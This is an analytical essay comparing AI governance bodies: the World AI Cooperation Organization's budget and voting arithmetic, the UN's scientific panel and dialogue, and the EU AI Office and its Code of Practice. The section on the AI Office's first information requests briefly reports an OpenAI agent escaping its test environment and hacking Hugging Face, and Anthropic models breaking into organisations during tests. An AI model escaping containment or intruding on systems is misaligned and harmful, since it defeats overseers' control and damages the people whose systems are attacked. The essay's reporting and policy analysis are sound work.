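In a hypothetical budget, one large member pays 50 units, seven middle-sized members pay 10 each, and thirty small ones pay 1 each, for a total of 150 units. If the budget is $15 million, a unit costs $100,000, so the large member pays $5 million, a third of the total, and a small one pays $100,000. The large member has only one of the 38 votes, but if it left and the budget stayed the same, everyone else would have to pay 50% more. The year's notice would give them time to cut spending or find another donor, but they would still hesitate to provoke the large member.

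WAICO can also receive money from outside governments, international organisations, companies and individuals. The Council must approve these gifts, and they may not distort WAICO's purposes. GPAI once gave every member a veto over its centres' outside funding. In WAICO, a two-thirds vote could approve a gift despite objections, so a company with allies in enough governments might find it easier to contribute.

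The treaty also allows "lawful revenue generated from cooperative projects". Magliveras takes this to mean that WAICO may sell services. WAICO is also meant to match members that need AI systems with members that can supply them, and the obvious suppliers would usually be Chinese companies. If WAICO earned money from projects it had arranged, its staff would have a reason to favor making deals over warning buyers about what they were getting. The Council could prevent this conflict of interest in its financial regulations, which it has yet to write.

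### The first three ratifications

China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The decision, printed in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), is a single sentence with no reservation. The agreement needed two more ratifications after China's.

Three members would be very few for a world organisation. Magliveras warns that two of them would form a quorum and one vote could carry a decision. The danger is real, but the arithmetic is slightly off. One vote out of two is less than the required two-thirds, so both members would have to agree unless one abstained, since abstentions usually don't count as votes. Likewise, a bare quorum of the first 29 signatories would need 14 votes to pass a decision, not Magliveras's 13.

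If all three early members attended, two of them could outvote the third, even if the third were China. The low threshold therefore gives an advantage to whichever states ratify first, but it does not give China control. The early members could elect a chair, write the rules of procedure and settle the contributions while most signatories were still waiting for their parliaments. A later Council could reverse these choices, but with 38 members voting it would need 26 votes, so 13 members could block a change. China has already ratified, so it is certain to be one of the early members. It could remove the problem by asking the others to postpone these decisions until, say, twenty states have ratified.

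Magliveras does not describe how members amend the treaty or how they choose the head of the Secretariat. SESEC describes WAICO as still finalising its leadership. If the Council elects the head under its ordinary rule, thirteen members can block any candidate, including China's, and China would need twelve allies to block one. If the host nominates the candidate and the Council only confirms the choice, equal votes would matter much less.

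The amendment rule would be better evidence of whether China has limited its own power. A two-thirds rule would let the other members move an office or change the budget system against China's wishes. A unanimity rule would mostly protect the state that wrote the original text, even though it would give every state a veto.

### What the coding study found

Guey and colleagues completed their comparison of fifteen AI governance instruments in June 2026, a month before the signing. They gave each one a score for breadth, from 0 for a club to 1 for an instrument open to every state. They then scored how much its founding text emphasised various principles, at 0, 0.5 or 1 for each, and combined five of these scores:

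orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

WAICO scored +2, which is what a text would score if it fully emphasised the first three and half emphasised the other two (3 − 1).

| Instrument or institution | Orientation | Breadth | Formal structure (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
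| BRICS statement on AI | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Global Partnership on AI | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would fill an empty position. They argue that only WAICO and China's own 2023 initiative combine universal membership with an emphasis on sovereignty and development. Their scores suggest the position is less empty than they claim. They describe UNESCO's recommendation, which is open to all and scores +1.0, as near the center, but they place GPAI, which scores −1.0, firmly on the side of rights and safety. By the same standard, UNESCO belongs on the other side, next to WAICO. WAICO would then be new more for how little its founding language emphasized rights than for its interest in poorer countries.

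The study's finding about development is more reliable. None of the eight Western and like-minded instruments made closing the gap between rich and poor countries a central goal, and six scored zero on it. Six of the other seven instruments received the highest score. Governments that care most about getting access to AI therefore had good reason to want an alternative to the existing clubs.

All these scores depend on judgment, and nobody tested whether a second coder would reach the same ones. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, though they published their data so that others can check it. The fifteen cases they coded are a small selection from more than a hundred. Most importantly, they coded WAICO from a statement of intentions but several rivals from finished legal texts. A proposal can promise openness without specifying who pays or who votes. WAICO's score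 of 1 for formal structure is already out of date because the treaty supplies a charter, voting rules and a defined membership, which would raise the score to at least 3.

Guey and colleagues made three predictions that the signing could have proved wrong: members would come mainly from developing countries, entry would carry no political condition, and there would be little overlap with GPAI. All three have held so far. Only three states out of 37 overlap, but they are among just eight GPAI member countries outside the OECD. The division between the two bodies seems to follow OECD membership more than GPAI membership, and some states outside the OECD have been willing to join both.

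### An open door in one power's house

Governments that earlier clubs never invited can easily see the case for WAICO. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes Guterres as saying in Shanghai that "every nation needs a seat at the table" and reports that he called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative. Hárs noticed, however, that he did not explicitly endorse WAICO. Both can be true, and Guterres had obvious reasons to encourage wider participation without taking China's side.

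Members may also get practical help, which a government with few AI engineers may value far more than a vote on principles. China has offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training, according to CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026). Veronika Blablová, a researcher quoted in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), says Xi also promised regional cooperation centers and an AI system for weather warnings. She thinks sudden changes in American policy on access to advanced models could make China look like the more predictable partner. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) cites an Asian diplomat who told Reuters that China was already gaining ground in Southeast Asia by helping to build AI skills.

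China cannot take away a member's treaty vote by itself, but it can offer fewer training places next year or give them to other countries. WAICO's Council would have no say in this if China paid for the places directly. Blablová suspects that WAICO mostly gathers work China already does with individual governments into one organization. If she is right, the equal votes apply to the less valuable part of the arrangement.

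Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, an organisation that campaigns for free expression, is more worried. He told CEIAS that WAICO belongs to a set of parallel institutions under Beijing's leadership, built on a view of sovereignty that leaves little room for international human rights law. He thinks it could succeed without replacing any existing body. By training officials and coordinating standards, it could make Chinese practice seem normal to governments that then defend it elsewhere. This is plausible, and it would be hard to detect early because officials who adopt a method they learned in Shanghai may just think it is a good one. Caster concedes that China's leadership in this field is still more an aspiration than a fact.

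Magliveras goes further and imagines WAICO issuing legally binding principles without a new treaty. That would be a large step from the functions he lists, mainly aligning, coordinating and promoting. China could also be outvoted on rules for its own companies. Alicia García Herrero, an economist who also contributed to the CEIAS discussion, thinks China wants its downloadable models to become the world's default because they are cheap and anyone can adapt them. If she is right, China would gain a good deal from WAICO even if the Council never adopted any rules.

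A Council vote on safety standards would be revealing. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to jailbreak than comparable Western ones. Many WAICO members will run their public services on such models, so they have a strong interest in better testing, while Chinese developers would bear much of the cost. Twenty-six of the 38 members could adopt a demanding standard even if China voted against it. Chinese developers might still ignore the standard, but members could refuse to buy models that failed it.

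## The United Nations scientific panel and dialogue on AI

The United Nations has 193 members, five times as many as the World AI Cooperation Organization. In August 2025 its General Assembly, where each member has one vote, created two AI bodies for all members. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of forty experts who assess research, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies and other groups. States did not have to apply, pay a fee or profess any values to take part. Neither body can compel a government or company to act.

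### How the text changed

Both bodies began as recommendations of an expert group that the Secretary-General set up in 2023, according to IISD, a research institute. Governments accepted the idea in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement of September 2024, but left the details for later. The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain then led the negotiations, as Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process on defining AI Scientific Panel* reports. Between February and July 2025 they issued an outline and five drafts. Two questions kept getting new answers:

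| Text (2025) | Who chooses the experts | What the talks lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Outline, 28 February | A selection committee | Non-binding results |
| Zero draft, 19 March | The Secretary-General appoints 20, and the Assembly elects 40 advisers | A summary by the co-chairs |
| Revision 1, 15 May | A committee of 20, half from states and half from the Secretary-General | A declaration for the Assembly to adopt |
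| Revision 2, 4 June | The Secretary-General proposes 40, and the Assembly appoints them | A chapter in the 2027 review of the Compact |
| Revision 3, 24 June | The same, with at most two per nationality | A separate Assembly resolution |
| Revision 4, 17 July | The same, with at most two per affiliation | A negotiated declaration |
| Resolution 79/325, 26 August | The same, with at most two per nationality or affiliation | "Common understandings" to feed into the review |

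The first revision, the most ambitious in design, included a Plenary on AI, a permanent committee of governments under the Assembly, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, a summary by a civil society project. The Plenary would have met twice a year to discuss the Panel's work and elected half of the committee that chose the experts. Negotiators dropped the Plenary three weeks later, as CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* notes. Governments thus lost a regular place to discuss AI between Dialogues, but this also removed a standing committee that might have pressured the experts.

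The Panel's task also shrank. The UN's outline, *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), would have had the Panel do horizon scanning, give early warnings and start its own research on gaps in countries' capacity. The General Assembly's final resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits the Panel to "existing research", excludes military AI, and calls for one yearly report that is relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive".

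A few clauses became stronger. The second revision, from early June, only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest (UN, 2025), while the third, from later that month, required them to (UN, 2025).

The drafts do not show which governments asked for which changes, so outsiders can only infer this from public statements. On 17 July the co-facilitators, Costa Rica's ambassador Chan Valverde (2025) and her Spanish colleague, tried to close the talks by placing the fourth revision under a silence procedure. They wrote to governments that the text would pass unless somebody objected by one o'clock the next afternoon. Somebody probably did, because the resolution differs in two important ways from the draft that the UN (2025) circulated that day. It restores the limit per nationality and requires the Secretary-General to consider states' own nominees. It also replaces the negotiated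 declaration with consultations on "common understandings", which is much vaguer.

The first change gave governments more influence over who sits on the Panel. Iran declared that the selection of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States", and others quietly agreed, according to Tech Policy Press. The second change would have suited the United States. Its technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI in September 2025, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, but that doesn't prove the US asked for the change. When the Assembly adopted the text, the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, said it had shown "considerable flexibility", so the bloc presumably gave up something as well.

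The outline for the Dialogue never included binding results, so nobody had to negotiate them away. The International Chamber of Commerce welcomed their absence in March (ICC, 2025).

### Forty names on one list

Panel members serve for three years in a personal capacity, so they do not represent their governments or employers. None may work for the UN. They elect two co-chairs, one of whom must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one, and up to three vice-chairs.

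The limit of two members per nationality ensures that at least twenty countries have a national on the Panel. It also caps Americans and Chinese nationals at 5% of the seats each. According to the Panel, as reported in The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%. The limit of two per affiliation has less effect. It stops one company from supplying three members, but twenty companies could in theory fill the whole Panel, since the rules require members to disclose conflicts of interest but don't bar people who have them.

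The Secretary-General had most of the power over the selection because he drew up a list of forty people that the Assembly had to accept or reject as a whole. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries had applied, according to the UN's *FAQ*, so about one in 65 succeeded. Ukraine's representative had "serious reservations" about an expert nominated by Russia who, he said, was a manager at a leading state-owned bank. But Ukraine could not vote on that person alone, and it abstained on the whole list.

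The resolution requires the Secretary-General to support both bodies from existing resources. States, companies and foundations may also donate, but their donations must be made public. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) reports that the secretariat would apparently depend on such donations, including from technology firms. Disclosure lets outsiders notice a conflict of interest, but a secretariat that needs the money may still hesitate to annoy a donor.

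The Panel is unusually free because, under one rule, the secretariat does not direct its scientific work and nobody at the UN reviews or approves its findings. By contrast, any member government can now hold up a report under GPAI's name. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, governments approve the summaries for policymakers line by line and set the timetable. Carbon Brief reported that they had failed at four meetings to agree when to publish the next three main reports. No single government can delay the AI Panel's report like that. But no government has endorsed the report either, so a minister can ignore an inconvenient finding without contradicting anything the country has approved.

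### The United States votes no

On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed the forty experts by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the UN's record of the meeting. The other 72 members did not vote. Newsday reported that America's allies voted in favor, as did Russia and China.

The American representative objected on grounds of sovereignty. She called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian help, "rather than attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Eight days later Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI", as AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports. He argued that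 AI could not lead to a brighter future under bureaucracies and centralised control.

Neither body can regulate anything, so the American complaint about regulation is mistaken if taken literally. The complaint about competence is also hard to sustain, because the UN Charter makes it the General Assembly's job to study and encourage international cooperation in economic and social matters. But the objection is more reasonable as a prediction. The G20 later based its principles on ones that a few rich countries wrote at the OECD. A government that expects the Dialogue's "common understandings" to become rules in the same way has good reason to oppose them early.

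The timing of the objection is odd because the US, like any member, could have asked for a vote on the Panel when the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, but it let the resolution pass without one. At the same meeting, the US asked for a vote on another text, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and lost 114 to 1, according to the UN's record.

### A first report and two days in Geneva

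At their first meeting, on 3 March, the experts elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. They wrote their first report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), and published it on 1 July. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* warns above all that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late. According to The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI*, the experts found that most countries cannot assess the most capable models and so depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit.

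The Panel also relies on what companies, government institutes and independent researchers choose to release, because it has no right to examine a model or demand a developer's data. It would not learn of a flaw that companies discussed only inside the Frontier Model Forum unless somebody passed it on. The UN describes the Panel as an early-warning system, but its experts can summarise a study only after somebody else has finished it, which makes the evidence dilemma worse.

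Delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 organisations attended the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. A UN statement in IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) promised every government "an equal seat". If the meeting ran for six hours a day and governments shared all of that time equally, each would have had less than four and a half minutes to speak, and the Panel and everyone else would have had none. When a meeting is this short, the people who choose the topics and write the summary have much more influence than those who only attend.

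The governments also had different priorities from the other participants. In written submissions beforehand, only they ranked capacity-building first, meaning help with skills, computing power and institutions, while most other groups ranked safety first. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) explains that many governments worry about access because they must choose between proprietary American systems and downloadable Chinese models.

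*Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, identifies access to technology as the one recurring theme that could produce commitments. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI that respects human rights law, but the statements of Japan, Türkiye, and the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights. Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77, so a bloc that gives small states more weight can also leave out some of their concerns.

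The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, nevertheless listed human rights among four areas of "emerging convergence", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The others were AI's promise for development, the gaps between countries, and the need to cooperate. By writing the summary, two small states could keep human rights on the agenda even though many governments had passed over the subject. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes their appointment as an effort to shift influence away from the Western countries that usually dominate such meetings.

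### Was weakness the price of agreement?

Some of the weakness came from using a General Assembly resolution. Assembly resolutions on subjects like AI are recommendations, so even a unanimous one could not have made a company open its models to inspectors. A treaty could have created binding duties, as supporters of an international AI agency want, but only for the states that ratified it.

A body with near-universal membership can still have strong powers. Almost every state has joined the UN, whose charter lets the Security Council issue binding orders. In exchange for these powers, five founders got permanent seats and vetoes, which made membership unequal. The US and China would presumably want something similar in any AI body that could restrict their developers. The governments that negotiated the Panel and Dialogue kept membership wide and equal but gave neither body binding powers,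 and many small states may well prefer that trade-off.

Other weaknesses came from this negotiation. The Assembly can pass resolutions by majority, and 117 states formed a large one in February. If they had agreed among themselves, those states could have kept the Plenary, the early warnings or the declaration over American objections. They also had other designs to draw on, and none of these options required the power to bind anyone. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, used lessons from nuclear proliferation, civil aviation and climate change. Their paper, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), recommended that each working group report every six months and include no more than three experts with industry ties.

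Buchanan and Tullock would have expected the last few governments to demand the most in return for agreeing. If governments weakened the text to keep US support, the consensus they gained lasted less than six months. They could not have known in the summer of 2025 that it would be so brief, and an early defeat for the US might have driven away other supporters of the Panel.

The Panel's lack of data has more to do with where companies build AI. If 190 states had promised to make their developers cooperate with the Panel but the US had refused, the experts would still have had no right to see unreleased models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A small club of governments without the US would have had the same problem.

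### What advice can change

*Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, considers binding global frameworks for AI essentially unachievable at present. But bodies without binding powers can make it harder for a country to go its own way. A ministry with two AI specialists cannot check a developer's claims by itself, but it can cite the Panel's finding that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and ask the developer to respond. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) suggests that the Dialogue could start work on a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Developers would have to take such a framework seriously if regulators or large customers adopted it.

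The next Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The co-chairs will choose the main topics and lead the consultations on common understandings. Saint Kitts and Nevis has about 50,000 people and would not have this much influence under any formula based on money or computing power.

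That influence may not reach the countries that matter most. *The Internet Had a North Star* (Komaitis, 2026) observes that the US and China were present in Geneva but reluctant to make collective commitments. The influence also will not necessarily favor safety. China has asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and many developing countries agree. If the US stays out of these discussions, it leaves the agenda to others and makes the outcome it fears more likely.

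Powerful participants can also take the discussion elsewhere. Just after the Dialogue, the ITU launched a commission on AI with more than forty members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. Stokel-Walker reports that the commission has no members from civil society or academia. Like the Panel, it can only advise, but many of its members can act on the advice themselves.

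The Assembly may revise the terms of both UN bodies, or let them lapse, when it reviews the Compact in the session that opens in September 2027. No founder can veto that decision. The US has shown that it will vote against even a weak Panel, so other governments would gain little by weakening the text again to win its consent. If they still cannot agree on a stronger mandate, American resistance was probably not the main reason the current mandate is weak.

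## The European Union's AI Office and AI Board

Unlike the UN's scientific panel, the European Union's AI Office can make a developer hand over documents and can fine one that refuses. These powers come from the AI Act, a 2024 law imposed on developers whether or not they accept it. For the EU's 27 member states, the law was closer to a negotiated agreement, because their governments bargained over the text for about three years.

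### Bargaining states and bound companies

Article 2 of the Act, as printed in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers every provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever it is based. A developer in California or Hangzhou can avoid the law only by staying out of a market of about 450 million people.

The member states had much more control over the text. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, both had to approve it. In the Council, a law of this kind needs the support of at least 15 states with at least 65% of the EU's population. It can be blocked by four or more states with more than 35% of the population. Germany, France and Italy together have about 47%, but they cannot block a law without a fourth state, which could be as small as Malta, with 0.1%.

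Late in 2023, those three governments opposed binding rules for foundation models, the large models behind systems like ChatGPT, and proposed codes of conduct instead. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes in *Byte by byte* (2023) how large technology companies pushed for much the same thing. That December, negotiators compromised by giving developers binding duties but leaving many of the details to a code of practice.

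No government voted against the final law. A government that had would still have had to apply it, because each state accepted the Council's voting rule as a condition of EU membership. The member states made the kind of bargain Buchanan and Tullock described, agreeing unanimously to a rule under which they might later lose, but developers never agreed to such a rule.

### Who decides what

The Act divides the work among five bodies:

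| Body | Who sits on it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office (Articles 64 and 88) | Staff of the European Commission, the EU's executive | Supervises general-purpose models |
| AI Board (65 and 66) | One representative per member state | Advises the Commission and the states |
| Scientific panel (68 and 90) | Independent experts whom the Commission selects | Warns the AI Office about dangerous models |
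| Advisory forum (67) | Companies, civil society and academics whom the Commission appoints | Gives opinions |
| National authorities (70 and 74) | Regulators that each state designates | Enforce the rules for most other AI systems |

Malta's vote counts as much as Germany's on the Board, which mostly gives advice, unlike in the Council, which makes law and weights governments' votes. According to the European Commission's *Article 65*, the representatives adopt the Board's rules of procedure by a two-thirds majority, or 18 votes out of 27, and those rules determine how the Board votes on everything else. One of the representatives chairs the Board. The AI Office attends without a vote, but it provides the secretariat and prepares the agenda.

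The scientific panel has more power than its UN counterpart. It can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, and its formal alert about a model can lead the AI Office to test that model. Its members must also be independent of AI developers, whereas the UN's experts only have to disclose their conflicts of interest. The advisory forum has to balance commercial and non-commercial interests, rather like the board of the Partnership on AI, but it makes no decisions.

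The AI Office holds the real power over developers. It can demand documents and information (Article 91), test a model, if necessary with access to its source code (Article 92), and require a developer to fix, restrict or withdraw it (Article 93). Article 101 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Model developers have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

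Article 101 caps fines on model developers at 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum fine is largest relative to turnover for the smallest developers. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, or 3%, while one with €200 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 7.5%. When small companies break the rules for AI systems, their maximum is the lower of the percentage and the fixed amount, but Article 101 has no such clause for models. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so it would probably never fine a small firm the maximum.

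The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when a model's training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission may change that threshold, but Parliament or the Council can block the change within three months. A developer just below the threshold therefore doesn't depend on its competitors to set it, though it might under the American companies' plan to regulate themselves.

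### The first demands for information

The AI Office used its new powers within a month of gaining them, sending its first requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, security and outside evaluation. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office.

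The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about incidents from that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic had found that its models broke into three organisations during tests. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). A voluntary body could probably have done nothing more, but the AI Office could ask again and back its request with the threat of a penalty.

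It is less clear that the Act covers what happened. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts question how far the Commission's powers extend, and four members of the European Parliament argue that the rules do not apply to research, testing or development. The Commission disagrees, and its spokesman told AFP that it could act from the testing phase onward if a loss of control affected the EU's internal market (*EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, The New Indian Express). If the lawmakers are right, the AI Office has authority over a model only once its developer offers it for sale, which may be after the most dangerous tests.

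### What the Digital Omnibus moved

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, gave the AI Office more of the work that national authorities would otherwise have done. The Office already had sole charge of general-purpose models. Since 2 August, it has also had sole charge of two groups of AI systems (the finished products that people use). The first is systems built on a model developed by the same company or corporate group, and the second is systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine.

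ChatGPT therefore falls to the AI Office, because OpenAI made both the model and the product. If a travel company builds its own assistant on OpenAI's model, the national authority supervises the assistant. Member states still supervise AI in several areas even when one company made both the model and the product, including critical infrastructure, the courts, and systems that police forces, border agencies or banks provide. Governments would understandably want to keep these areas. The Council of the EU (2026) compiled the drafting suggestions or comments that 21 member states sent on a single compromise text in early 2026.

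The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also sets out how the Office may investigate these systems. The Office can send a simple request, which a company may decline to answer, or a formal decision, which it must obey. Officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with help from the national police if someone obstructs them. They can inspect only premises in the EU, so they can visit an American developer's office in Dublin but not the laboratory in San Francisco where it trains its models. A company that resists can face a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover, or about €2.7 million for a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion.

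National authorities can no longer open their own cases under the Act against companies that the AI Office supervises. An authority that suspects one of these companies of breaking the rules can ask the Office to act, and the Office has four months to say whether it will and, if not, why. The Office must also notify the national authority before it takes a system off that country's market.

### A voluntary text under a binding law

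The Act states developers' duties in general terms, and the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how to meet them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal study, notes that the Act gives model developers a leading role in preparing the Code and everyone else a supporting role.

The AI Office initially leaned toward drafting the Code in private, but opened the process after public and political pressure, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening on 30 September 2024. The Commission had appointed thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, and these experts wrote the text and revised it after each round of comments. The chairs decided what went in, without a vote by participants. The Commission and the Board could then only find the result adequate or inadequate. When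 a member of the European Parliament complained that the Code exempted some developers from reporting the energy used in development, the Commission answered that it could not amend the text. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry in February 2026.

Model developers had separate workshops with the chairs. According to *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the invitation list. Other participants typed their questions into an online tool, where the ten most popular usually got an answer. They could not unmute themselves and could respond to other speakers only with emojis. The Commission had promised to circulate minutes of the developers' workshops, but participants told the investigators they never received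 them. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft, when the chairs said only minor changes were still possible.

Developers, for their part, complained that they were outnumbered. IAPP's *Looming challenges for the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* reports that they made up only about 4% of the participants, and Google told the Commission that other groups heavily outweighed them. But nobody voted, so private meetings with the people writing the text mattered much more than numbers. Developers knew which tests were practical and would not discuss their security in front of a thousand strangers, which was a good reason to meet privately but doesn't explain why the promised minutes failed to arrive.

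*Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the two campaign groups also complained to the Ombudsman about the consultants the Commission had hired to help run the process. One of the consultants, Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. The consultants organised meetings and, according to insiders, reviewed or summarised participants' written comments. They did not write the Code, but a summary can easily leave out a point the chairs would have wanted to see.

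### Why a regulator bargains over a voluntary code

A developer that refuses to sign the Code must still obey the Act and prove by other means that it does. The Commission mainly checks whether signatories follow the Code, which is less burdensome and more predictable for them. This should have put the Commission in a strong position, but Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) argue in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that some officials came to measure the Code's success by whether big companies signed it, so companies could win changes by threatening not to sign. They write that near the end of the drafting, a few leading American companies got bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text.

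Under Nash's bargaining solution, the more anxious the Commission is for a developer's signature, the weaker the Code will be, even if the law stays the same. Suppose that complying with the Act without the Code costs a developer 16 units, and that the Commission wants the Code to be as demanding as possible. If the developer refuses to sign, the Commission still gets 16 units' worth of compliance but loses 2 in extra checking, leaving 14. An equal split of the gains from signing gives a Code that costs the developer 15. If a refusal would also lose the Commission 6 in embarrassment, it would be left with only 8 without a signature, and the Code's cost to the developer would fall to 12.

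The Commission could also have approved the Code and given it "general validity" throughout the EU, whether or not particular companies signed it. Nemitz and Oueslati urged the Commission not to underuse this power. The Commission never used it, and the Digital Omnibus has since removed the clause that granted it. The Commission can still write common rules if it finds a code inadequate, but that would mean rejecting a text it has already endorsed.

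### What each group changed

Large developers had the most visible influence on the drafts. Google and Microsoft argued, in identical wording, that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should no longer be a risk that every developer of the most advanced models had to assess. The third draft, from March 2025, moved that risk to an optional list and replaced a duty to check the copyright status of outside datasets with "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". The changes matched what these companies had asked for, although the identical wording could have come from a shared trade association, and the chairs may have found the arguments convincing on their merits.

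In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), current and former members of the European Parliament told the commissioner in charge that it was "dangerous, undemocratic" to use a code to narrow what lawmakers had agreed in the Act. The final code partly addressed their objection. It requires developers of the most advanced models to assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. These developers must also consider risks to fundamental rights, but have more freedom to decide whether their own model poses one.

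Civil society's biggest success was probably the open process. Other results varied with what each group wanted. The Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* reports that the final text reflects most of its recommendations, but several of the companies that fund the Partnership are developers bound by the Act. WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, welcomed the documentation that developers must produce but regretted the lack of a stronger requirement for outside evaluation in its *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*. The European Writers' Council failed to win a requirement that developers list every copyrighted work they had used.

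Small firms' influence on the Code is the hardest to identify. The final Code lets small signatories ask the AI Office for help with evaluations, but the Act had already called for simpler ways for small companies to comply. Few small firms train models large enough for the safety chapter to apply. Most build products on other companies' models and need information about how those models work, which the Code requires developers to provide. Regulators want this information too, and that shared interest may have helped small firms more than their own lobbying did.

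### Who signed

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the deadline in the Act. About 26 companies had signed by 1 August, as Euronews (2025) reported. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists fewer:

| Response | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI |
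| Signed only the chapter on safety and security | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |
| Not on the list | DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers |

Companies may withdraw at any time, which may explain some of the difference. The Commission expects to review the Code at least every two years, and signatories must sign again to accept an update, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Each company can therefore refuse any new version, but it is still bound by the law behind the Code.

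Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports. Meta may have done rather well, because later drafts became more lenient after it attacked an early one as "regulatory overreach", and it still declined to sign. However, it must prove its compliance separately, and it has no place in the taskforce of signatories that discusses with the AI Office how to apply the Code.

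Cohere, whose chief executive made the cartel accusation against the leading American developers, signed the EU's Code on the same terms as those developers. It can also complain to a regulator that none of them controls.

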